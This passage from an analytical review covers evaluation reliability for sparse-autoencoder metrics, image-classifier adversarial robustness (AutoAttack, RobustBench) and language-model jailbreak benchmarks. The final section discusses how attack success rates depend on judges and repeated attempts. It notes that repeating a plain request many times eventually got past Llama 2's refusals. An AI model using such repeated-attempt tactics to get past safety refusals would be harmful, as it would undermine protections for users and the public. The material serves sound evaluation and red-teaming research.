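| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, top 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, top 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

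For TPP with 50 latents, s is 0.021, so the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.021, or about 0.083. This SAE's mean score is 0.094, so another SAE would have to score above 0.177, nearly twice as high, or below 0.011 for one run of each to show a reliable difference.

By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3s, and averaging five lowers it to about 1.5s. (His text gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula.) For TPP with 50 latents, five runs would lower the threshold to about 0.03. The noise also differs by up to a factor of two between SAEs, so careful users will measure it on their own SAEs.

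### Scores during training

A metric can have low noise and still fail to pick the better SAE. Chanin next trained four very different SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at k = 50 and k = 100) and scored them at 28 checkpoints.

Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp rose during training, as did RAVEL's main score. TPP and SCR scores fell for all four SAEs when the harness removed 50 or more latents. At SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, scores also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens.

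Chanin treats a falling score as a fault in the metric, which assumes that training improves the quality being measured. But training directly rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, and sparsity encourages absorption, so an SAE could improve in some ways and get worse in others. This defence of the metrics is hard to apply to TPP, because the direction of change can depend on N, the number of latents removed. TPP scores rose for all four SAEs with 10 latents removed, but fell with 50 removed.

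People who develop SAEs usually compare small variations on one design. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, n, each from three random starting points. For each of 34 scores, he calculated how much of the variation came from each of three sources: the variant, the starting point and the choice of checkpoint. He counted a score as reliable evidence of a difference if the variant accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variation, a share that chance alone produced in fewer than one in a thousand simulated trials.

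Only seven of the 34 scores passed. Three measure reconstruction and one measures how many latents are ever active, so these four are among the basic statistics that SAEBench was meant to improve on. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's main score. Autointerp failed because its scores differed far more between starting points and checkpoints than between variants, although they had varied fairly little when Chanin rescored a single SAE.

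Even among the scores that passed, the winner depended on the score. The variant with n = 1 did best on the four basic statistics from every starting point, while n = 2 always did best on sae-probes with five latents. On SCR at its standard setting, each starting point produced a different winner. That would happen 38 per cent of the time if winners were picked at random, so it is weak evidence by itself, but a developer who trained each variant only once would have just one of these results to rely on.

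### SAEs trained on known features

Chanin checked whether the metrics track the real quality of an SAE by using artificial activation vectors from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). A program made these vectors, so their true features are known.

1. It picks 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, one for each feature, and adjusts them to reduce their overlap.
2. For each sample it decides which features are active. Some are far more common than others. Many belong to family trees, in which a feature such as "dog" can be active only if "animal" is.
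3. It gives each active feature a random strength and adds up the directions, multiplied by their strengths.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these samples, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. To measure their true quality, he paired each latent with a feature and averaged the cosine similarity between their directions (1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles). He also wrote synthetic versions of the probing, TPP and SCR tasks. The table below gives the rank correlation between true quality and each metric, where 1 means the SAEs rank in the same order on both and −1 means the reverse. He ran probing with 1, 4 and 16 latents, and TPP and SCR with 10, 100 and 500 latents removed.

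| Metric | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, on features too rare for these SAEs to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, but its scores cluster near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

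SCR doesn't reliably give better SAEs higher scores, which is a more basic problem. Chanin built a perfect SAE by copying in the true features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at the standard setting. When the harness removed 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

TPP tracked quality better on features that these SAEs had probably never learned than on features they had, which a valid metric shouldn't do. However, the evidence against TPP from synthetic data depends on the dataset. Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of the data, in which features were more common, less common or more variable in strength. With the perfect SAE and some deliberately damaged ones included, TPP's correlation with quality at its standard setting was 0.18 on the original data and between 0.65 and 0.77 on the altered versions. These figures are imprecise because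 only nine SAEs were tested on each altered version, but they make TPP's noise a stronger reason to avoid it than its results on synthetic data.

Autointerp and RAVEL both need real language, so Chanin couldn't test them this way. But he ran all six evaluations on a damaged SAE for Gemma 2 2B, whose decoder he had shuffled so that every latent had the wrong direction. Sparse probing scored 0.857, compared with 0.858 for the undamaged SAE, and the scores for sae-probes and autointerp didn't change. These three tests depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29 and SCR from 0.21 to about zero.

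The most reliable metric in the audit can't detect a useless decoder. This matters for editing a model with an SAE, because the decoder determines what an edit does. Chanin recommends dropping TPP and SCR, which would leave RAVEL as the only one of the six evaluations that can detect a damaged decoder.

### SAEs with random parts

Chanin also scored an SAE whose weights were all random. On sparse probing with five latents, it got 0.74 and the trained SAE got 0.86. On autointerp, it got 0.69 and the trained SAE got 0.79. In SAEBench's version of autointerp, ten of the fourteen passages are random and usually don't activate the latent, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 0.71, slightly above the random SAE's 0.69.

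Researchers were already checking interpretability methods against randomness in 2018. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that some methods for highlighting important pixels still produced much the same picture.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first generated synthetic data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Every SAE had the right number of latents and L0.

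When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, which shows that the task was possible. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the data. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

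Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real models with part of each SAE held at random values:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each latent are random. The thresholds and the decoder learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.

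These are their results for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. Causal editing is the RAVEL score.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

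On autointerp, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. This autointerp test used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so guessing would score 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched trained SAEs on both. The appendix reports 30 comparisons for each metric, across two models and three layers. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for probing with one latent and in 20 for editing. With three seeds per SAE, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equal.

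Another reason many of the close results in editing mean little is that hardly any of the edits worked. Two-thirds of those comparisons come from a later layer of Gemma and from Llama 3 8B, where trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and frozen ones 0.48 to 0.52. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave both the intended fact and all others unchanged.

### How random the baselines are

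Chanin's shuffled decoder helps interpret these results. Probing and autointerp depend only on the encoder, which still learns when the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen, so high scores for the frozen and soft-frozen decoder baselines don't show that random latents pass the tests. The frozen encoder is the stricter baseline for these metrics, and it did worse. It scored 0.64 on probing with one latent, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7 on autointerp.

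The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 latents being able to reach a given true feature is below 1 in 10^315. This rules out an exact match, but a latent can still partially match a feature. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a true feature at right angles to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f is allowed because its cosine similarity with r is 0.8. Its similarity with f is 0.6, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn to match a feature much more closely than a random direction would.

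Results with tighter limits on the movement address part of this objection. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, a latent can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with such a feature, and the SAE still scored 0.68 on editing. With no movement at all, it scored 0.56. A small amount of learning in the decoder therefore accounts for most of the editing performance, and the soft-frozen SAE is better described as restricted than as random.

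The baselines still show that good scores don't require latents that closely match the model's features, so an autointerp score of 0.88 doesn't prove that an SAE has found those features. The SAE's margin over the baselines is more informative.

### Whether synthetic features resemble real ones

Both studies use synthetic data in which every concept is a direction and activations are simple sums. Real models may not work like this. Karvonen and colleagues cite research suggesting that some concepts are spread over several latents.

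Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their data as a lower bound, arguing that an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. They also show that several patterns from real models reappear in their data. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have better latents but worse reconstruction than other designs on both real models and the synthetic data. These similarities are decent support for using the data to test SAEs. The lower-bound argument is weaker for testing metrics, because Chanin had to invent synthetic versions of the tasks, and a metric could fail on those but work on real biographies.

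Korznikov and colleagues use simpler data, with independent features, and argue that realistic data would only be harder. But their features are also closer together than those in *SynthSAEBench*, where the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. A similar calculation for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions gives more than 0.3.

To check their result, they ran the same four designs on *SynthSAEBench*. TopK again did best and Matryoshka came last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best at recovering features on the same data. The two groups used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so using the same dataset does not guarantee comparable results unless the protocol is also the same.

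Those extra results also weaken the case against reconstruction. At an L0 of 20, the four designs ranked in the same order on variance explained as on features recovered. In that experiment, reconstruction was still a poor guide to how many features an SAE had found, since Matryoshka explained 77 per cent of the variance with an average similarity to the true features of only 0.31.

Chanin wrote the audit alone and also co-wrote both SAEBench and *SynthSAEBench*, which supplies the audit's ground truth. He helped to implement the absorption metric, which the audit leaves out. These ties do not suggest bias in favour of SAEBench, since he criticises it and his code and SAEs are public. When he compared his SAEBench scores for one SAE with the published ones, all but one were within 0.012. However, his conclusions about SCR and TPP from synthetic tasks would be more convincing if somebody else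 had designed those tasks.

### Repairs

The most developed fix is sae-probes, which is already part of SAEBench. Chanin thinks its larger set of datasets and better-trained probes could be a model for the other metrics. He also recommends replacing random samples of latents with reproducible ones. When he scored the same 1,000 latents each time, the standard deviation of autointerp fell from 0.004 to 0.002, though it isn't obvious how to choose corresponding latents in two different SAEs. *CE-Bench* (2025) instead proposes a separate benchmark for SAE interpretability.

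Korznikov and colleagues propose a short protocol for developers of new SAE designs. The developer trains all three frozen baselines on the same data with the same settings, scores them on every metric used to support the new SAE, repeats this with several seeds, and reports the gap for each metric separately. Two additions would follow from the audit. A gap should count only if it exceeds the minimum reliable difference, and the baselines should include an SAE with a shuffled decoder, because it shows which metrics ignore the decoder.

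A small group can afford to run these baselines. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one A100, a common data-centre chip, so three baselines with three seeds each would take about 108 hours. Shuffling a decoder requires no training.

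## Image robustness: how one benchmark became the common reference

The two groups studying SAEs used the same data and still disagreed about which design was best. Until about 2020, researchers defending image classifiers against attack had a worse version of this problem, because new defences regularly did well in their inventors' tests and then failed in somebody else's.

### Small changes to the pixels

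An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. Researchers often study them using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and trucks.

The threat model is norm-bounded, which means it limits the size of the change δ, as measured by a norm. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, written ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit ε is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each can change by at most 8 steps, or about 3 per cent of the range. Another common threat model uses the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall size of the change. In both cases the attacker has a full copy of the model.

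Robust accuracy is then the share of test images x, with correct labels y, for which the classifier f gives f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The most popular way to search for a δ that changes the label is called projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Calculate the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error changes with each colour value.
2. Move every value a small step in the direction that increases the error.
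3. If any value has moved by more than ε, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the budget runs out.

The tester chooses PGD's step size, the number of steps and the way of measuring error. Bad choices make the attack fail, so the model looks more robust than it is. Two papers could therefore both report accuracy "under PGD" even though the attacks differed greatly in strength.

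### Defences that failed a second test

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, taken from seven papers. They wrote attacks to fool the classifier and the detector together, and defeated all ten. Five methods gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98 per cent of adversarial images of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attack designed to evade the detector succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10 per cent larger.

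Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they stopped PGD by making the gradient useless, even though adversarial examples still existed. For example, a defence might clean each image with an operation that has no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image is nearly identical to the original, an attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing. With this and similar techniques, the team reduced six of the seven defences, used on their own, to between 0 and 9 per cent accuracy, while the other kept 55 per cent.

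One of the two remaining defences was adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples generated during training. It kept 47 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not contradict its inventors' claims.

Researchers then tried to improve their testing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offered a checklist of common mistakes, but warned that its items were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with results from an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence.

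In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used well-known tools to break all thirteen of the defences they tested, which came from ICLR and two other leading conferences. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. It does show that surviving an adaptive attack by its own inventors is weak evidence that a defence is robust. The inventors of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth never replied.

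### A fixed set of attacks

Croce and Hein (2020) thought the field needed a test that required no tuning. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings on every model.

The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting with large steps and halving them when progress stalls. The first measures error with cross-entropy, the usual choice, whose gradient can vanish when a classifier is extremely confident. The second uses a ratio of differences between the classifier's scores for the possible labels, so multiplying all the scores by a thousand doesn't change the result. On a model that labelled 81 per cent of ordinary images correctly, the first attack left accuracy at 80 per cent and the second reduced it to 41 per cent.

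The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It doesn't use gradients, so obfuscating gradients doesn't defend against it.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose two of the attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 images, and at least one of them fools it on 55. Robust accuracy is then at most 45 per cent, because an attacker can use whichever attack works. An earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, averaged accuracy over attacks, which would give 60 per cent for these two.

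Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 models from recent papers. In 48 cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had claimed. It was lower by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. In the remaining case it was 0.03 points higher, and the model's developers had used an attack that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein also adapted AutoAttack to test defences that involve randomness. All nine results were below the original claims, seven of them by more than 10 points.

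These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Claimed robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25 | 68.7 | 36.45 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled data | 89.69 | 62.5 | 59.53 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 58.6 | 29.35 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 52.4 | 18.50 |
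| Original adversarial training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| Restricting the hidden space | 89.16 | 32.32 | 0.28 |

The claimed accuracies were wrong, and so was the order in which they ranked the methods. Original adversarial training ranks fifth in this list by claimed accuracy but second under AutoAttack. Anyone who relied on the published figures would have mistaken several newer but worse ideas for large improvements on it.

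### From a test to a leaderboard

Later in 2020, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. All eight of them worked at universities.

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks because each defence needs its own. RobustBench addresses this objection by limiting which defences can enter. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, must give the same output each time for the same image, and must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

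The rules may exclude some good defences. Croce and colleagues note that randomness can improve robustness, and they admit that their restrictions may bias the leaderboard. They preferred reliable scores for some defences to unreliable scores for all, and promised to relax the rules if somebody found a reliable standard test for the rest. This seems the right choice for a leaderboard, but it means that the top-ranked model is only the best of those admitted.

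A new entry also needs a public paper describing the method. The method's developers must share the model's weights with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark its score as unverified and can remove the entry later.

With the inventors' permission, the organisers also put more than 80 models in a public collection called the Model Zoo. People who develop attacks had mostly been testing them on the same two defences, and on one of these the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points. The collection's wider range of models makes it harder for an attack to look good by chance or by tuning.

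AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples even for models that RobustBench admits, so the benchmark has a rule for spotting suspicious results. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it works with less information and should usually do worse than the attacks that do. If it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks have finished, AutoAttack issues a warning, and the organisers flag the entry and try an adaptive attack.

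The organisers based the rule on their experience with k-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. AutoAttack had already reduced the defence's accuracy from the claimed 52.4 per cent to 18.5 per cent. When the organisers ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4 per cent. Outsiders can also submit stronger attacks on any entry, and the leaderboard shows both the AutoAttack figure and the lowest accuracy that anyone has obtained.

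### Why rival groups could accept the results

Most researchers had settled on the threat model before the leaderboard existed, so RobustBench could adopt limits that their papers already used. The threat model was also precise enough to show when two results weren't quite comparable. An early copy of the RobustBench site marks the entries that used a limit of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

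A computer can check whether an attack has succeeded by confirming that no pixel value has changed by more than ε and running the classifier on the altered image. A defender who doubts a result can ask for the altered images and repeat the check. Calculating an attack success rate for a language model, by contrast, requires someone to judge whether the output is harmful.

Croce and Hein could not include every defence they wanted in their original study, because some developers didn't reply and others couldn't supply a model or even code. RobustBench made access to the model a condition of entry, so a company that kept its weights secret from everyone could not get a verified score.

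Finally, the test is quick to run, so other groups can check a surprising claim instead of arguing about it. AutoAttack needs about as much computation as researchers were already using, on average, to test their own defences. A demonstration in the README, the introductory page for RobustBench's software, runs two of the four attacks on 50 images in 17 seconds.

### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

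In late 2020, the best model on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 65.87 per cent. A model from a 2024 paper by Bartoldson and colleagues holds the record at 73.71 per cent, according to the copy of the *robustbench* README on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed that model first in June 2026.

Updates to the leaderboard seem to have slowed. Ecosyste.ms recorded in August 2025 that the code had last changed in March. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 defended models on the main CIFAR-10 list, none from after 2024.

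Researchers still use AutoAttack, however. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark for adversarial robustness", and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it in a study of privacy. This makes AutoAttack a de facto standard, regardless of how often the organisers update their website.

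Not everyone runs AutoAttack in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tests models on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and leaves out the FAB attack, on the grounds that it is too weak to affect the results. Its scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. The paper tests older models in the same way, so its own comparisons are fair, but its scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

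The rule on stronger attacks also appears to have changed which model ranks first. Bunzel gives the model MeanSparse a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but the README gives it 73.10 per cent and puts it second. For several other models, the README lists the lowest accuracy from any attack instead of the AutoAttack score, so someone probably found a stronger attack on MeanSparse that lowered its score.

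### What a high score leaves out

Every score on the leaderboard is an upper bound on a model's true robustness. Mathematical proofs give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true figure, so RobustBench doesn't report it. Inventors may also tune their defences to AutoAttack in particular. The main protection against this is adaptive attacks from outsiders, which depend on people being willing to do the work.

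A larger problem is that real images change in many other ways. In an example from the README, an ordinary classifier correctly labelled 74.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog added, while three classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes were correct on 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 per cent. Optimising for the leaderboard can therefore make a model much less accurate in conditions that, for example, a driverless car would often meet.

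Fog is an unfavourable case, though. According to the README, adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in the same dataset, which also include blur and noise. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on photographs from other sources. These models were often more accurate on ordinary images too, which may partly explain their better results.

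Robustness to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee robustness to another. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against attacks bounded by a different norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points for ten models from the leaderboard. That figure needs checking, because the paper lists one network with the robust accuracy that the README lists for a much larger one.

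Defended models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Bunzel finds that those on the main CIFAR-10 list correctly label 87.5 per cent of ordinary images on average, about 7.6 points less than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. For the 41 models with an exact match, the gap is 7.9 points. The leaderboard shows accuracy on ordinary images but ranks models by robust accuracy, so a developer who expects few attacks could be better off with a model further down the list, or an undefended one.

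## Language-model robustness: what an attack success rate measures

Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and many also filter prompts and responses. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these safeguards. Papers on jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate. This rate depends on the attack and the model, but also on how the testers configured them, which requests they chose, and how many attempts they allowed. Unlike a RobustBench score, it also depends on a judge to decide which attempts succeeded, and judges make mistakes.

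### Three shared benchmarks from 2024

Early studies often counted an attack as successful if the reply didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that a reply can avoid all such phrases and still contain nothing useful to an attacker.

In 2024, three teams released more consistent benchmarks. HarmBench supplied 400 harmful requests and its own judge, a language model trained to detect whether a reply shows a specified harmful behaviour. JailbreakBench, whose team included several of RobustBench's builders, fixed the list of requests, the threat models and the test settings. It also required anyone submitting an attack to publish the prompts the attack produced. Its judge was a general-purpose language model with fixed instructions to label each reply safe or unsafe.

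StrongREJECT concentrated on the scoring. Its developers argued that a yes-or-no verdict exaggerates an attack's success when the model doesn't refuse but says little of any use. Their judge decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, a convincing but vague answer (s = 2, c = 4) scores 0.5, and only a fully specific and fully convincing answer scores 1.

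Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) note in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that each benchmark still has its own list of harms, so a result for one kind of harm doesn't carry over to another benchmark. They also couldn't always reproduce published success rates, partly because "success" can mean that the model didn't refuse, that it made a real attempt to answer, or that it gave the attacker what they asked for.

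The *JailbreakBench* entry in AIMS, a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks, now lists the benchmark as saturated. The entry records different judges' verdicts under separate grading protocols, which is sensible given how much the judges can disagree.

### Comparing like with like

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, published in January 2026 by six researchers at Microsoft, treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, testers have to state what counts as success, which population of requests they care about, and what conditions the attacker works under. Two rates can be compared if they estimate comparable probabilities (conceptual coherence) and each rate validly measures its own probability (measurement validity).

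The Microsoft team found invalid comparisons between attack success rates in well-known papers on jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues, for example, had reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own attack and 31 per cent for an older one. They scored their attack on the best of 392 replies to each request, but the older attack on only one. If a single attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98 per cent.

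Extra attempts can also change which settings look dangerous. Suppose that under one setting, two of ten requests always succeed and the other eight never do, while under another, each of the ten succeeds a fifth of the time. With one attempt per request, the average success rate is 20 per cent under both settings. With 49 attempts per request, where one success is enough, the rate stays at 20 per cent under the first setting but rises to nearly 100 per cent under the second. The team saw a milder version of this effect when they repeated part of Huang and colleagues' experiment. The one-attempt rate stayed at about 20 per cent across most settings, while the best-of-49 rate varied widely.

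This makes repeating the plain request an important baseline. When the team sent each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, 83 per cent succeeded at least once. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, also with about 50 attempts each, reported 88 per cent for its best attack on the same model. The judges were not identical, so the five-point difference is hard to interpret, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60 per cent.

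Another problem was that many of the 160 requests were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the team thought that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80 per cent in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as evidence of weak safeguards. A better judge could not have fixed this problem, because the models were right to answer at least some of the requests.

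### What judge errors do to a rate

Suppose that attacks on a model really succeed at a rate p. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose two hypothetical models each have a true attack success rate of 10 per cent, and a judge recognises 90 per cent of real successes. If the judge's false positive rate is 2 per cent on the first model's replies, the observed rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.02 × 90 = 10.8 per cent. If it is 15 per cent on the second model's replies, the observed rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.15 × 90 = 22.5 per cent. The second model then looks about twice as easy to attack, although the true rates are the same.

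The safer a model is, the more its score depends on the judge's false positives, because more attacks fail and can be misjudged as successes. False positives account for 13.5 of the second model's 22.5 points.

Testers who know both error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second model this gives (22.5 − 15) / (90 − 15), which is the correct 10 per cent. But the correction requires the judge's error rates for each model and each attack, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* says that studies of jailbreaks rarely report them. The judge's overall accuracy isn't enough. In the paper's example, a judge classifies 80 per cent of the replies from each of two models correctly, and the actual attack success rate is 50 per cent for both, yet the observed rates are 46 and 60 per cent.

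Andriushchenko and colleagues found that two of their judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

### Judges that disagree

Mu tested six automated judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. The first contains 400 replies, including refusals. The second contains 330 replies with the refusals removed, which makes it harder.

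JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, was the best judge on both sets. Its F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a judge misses real successes or reports false ones, was 92.5 on the first set. StrongREJECT scored 89.8, HarmBench 88.5 and JailbreakBench 81.2, the lowest of the six. On the second set, JADES scored 89.3, StrongREJECT 85.0 and JailbreakBench 69.6. JADES's false positive rate was 5.8 per cent on the first set and 3.9 per cent on the second.

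JailbreakBench's results on the second set show how a judge's errors can cancel. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge reported about 85 successes, of which people agreed with 55, and missed 18 of the 73 successes that people found. The attack success rate it measured would therefore be 26 per cent, close to the 22 per cent that people found, although more than a third of its reported successes were wrong. The judge would report about 13 per cent for a model whose true rate was 2 per cent if its error rates stayed the same.

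Mu ran five of the six judges on the same language model, which makes the comparison fairer but means the scores don't measure those judges as released. The developers of JADES made the first set, which could have helped JADES there, but JADES also did best on the second set, which a rival team made.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to score eight attacks on three small open models. The first judge checked only for refusal phrases, the second was a trained classifier, and the third followed StrongREJECT's instructions. For one attack, the first judge counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0 per cent), the second 94 (62.7 per cent) and the third 4 (2.7 per cent). That attack ranked as the most successful of the eight under the first two judges and the least successful under the third. Of 50 replies the team examined, 31 only restated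 the request.

No judge was consistently the strictest. Another attack had a success rate of zero according to the classifier and 37.3 per cent according to the judge with StrongREJECT's instructions. Not all the replies had human labels, so each judge's error rate is unknown. With only 50 requests per model, small differences between attacks could be due to chance, but sampling error can't explain the difference between 2.7 and 96 per cent.

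### Repeated attempts and repeated verdicts

Nguyen and colleagues also changed how many replies two of the attacks could use. Under the original settings, the first attack led the second by 32 percentage points. When both could use at most five replies per request, the first trailed by 50 points. But they also changed how the first attack searched for prompts, so they can't attribute the whole reversal to the number of replies.

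In a separate test, Llama 2 7B received 50 unaltered requests. When each request was sent once, none of the three judges found a success. When each was sent 100 times, the judge looking for refusals found a success for every request, and the judge with StrongREJECT's instructions found one for half of them. A model that refuses a request once may therefore not refuse it every time, which is a safety concern. However, some of the replies were incoherent, and repeated attempts give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it has an 87 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies.

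Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, propose a stricter rule that counts a jailbreak only if the judge returns a harmful verdict every time in repeated evaluations. Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. One attack's rate fell from 96 to 80 per cent, but the ranking of the attacks did not change.

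The whole drop came from the judge. When the team set the judge's temperature to 0, which removes nearly all randomness from its verdicts, requiring ten verdicts gave the same rate as requiring one. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the rates by 15 to 54 percentage points, with the largest fall from 86 to 32 per cent. (The paper's introduction calls the 54-point change an increase, which contradicts its results.) The seed-to-seed comparisons used only ten requests, so one changed verdict could move a rate by ten points.

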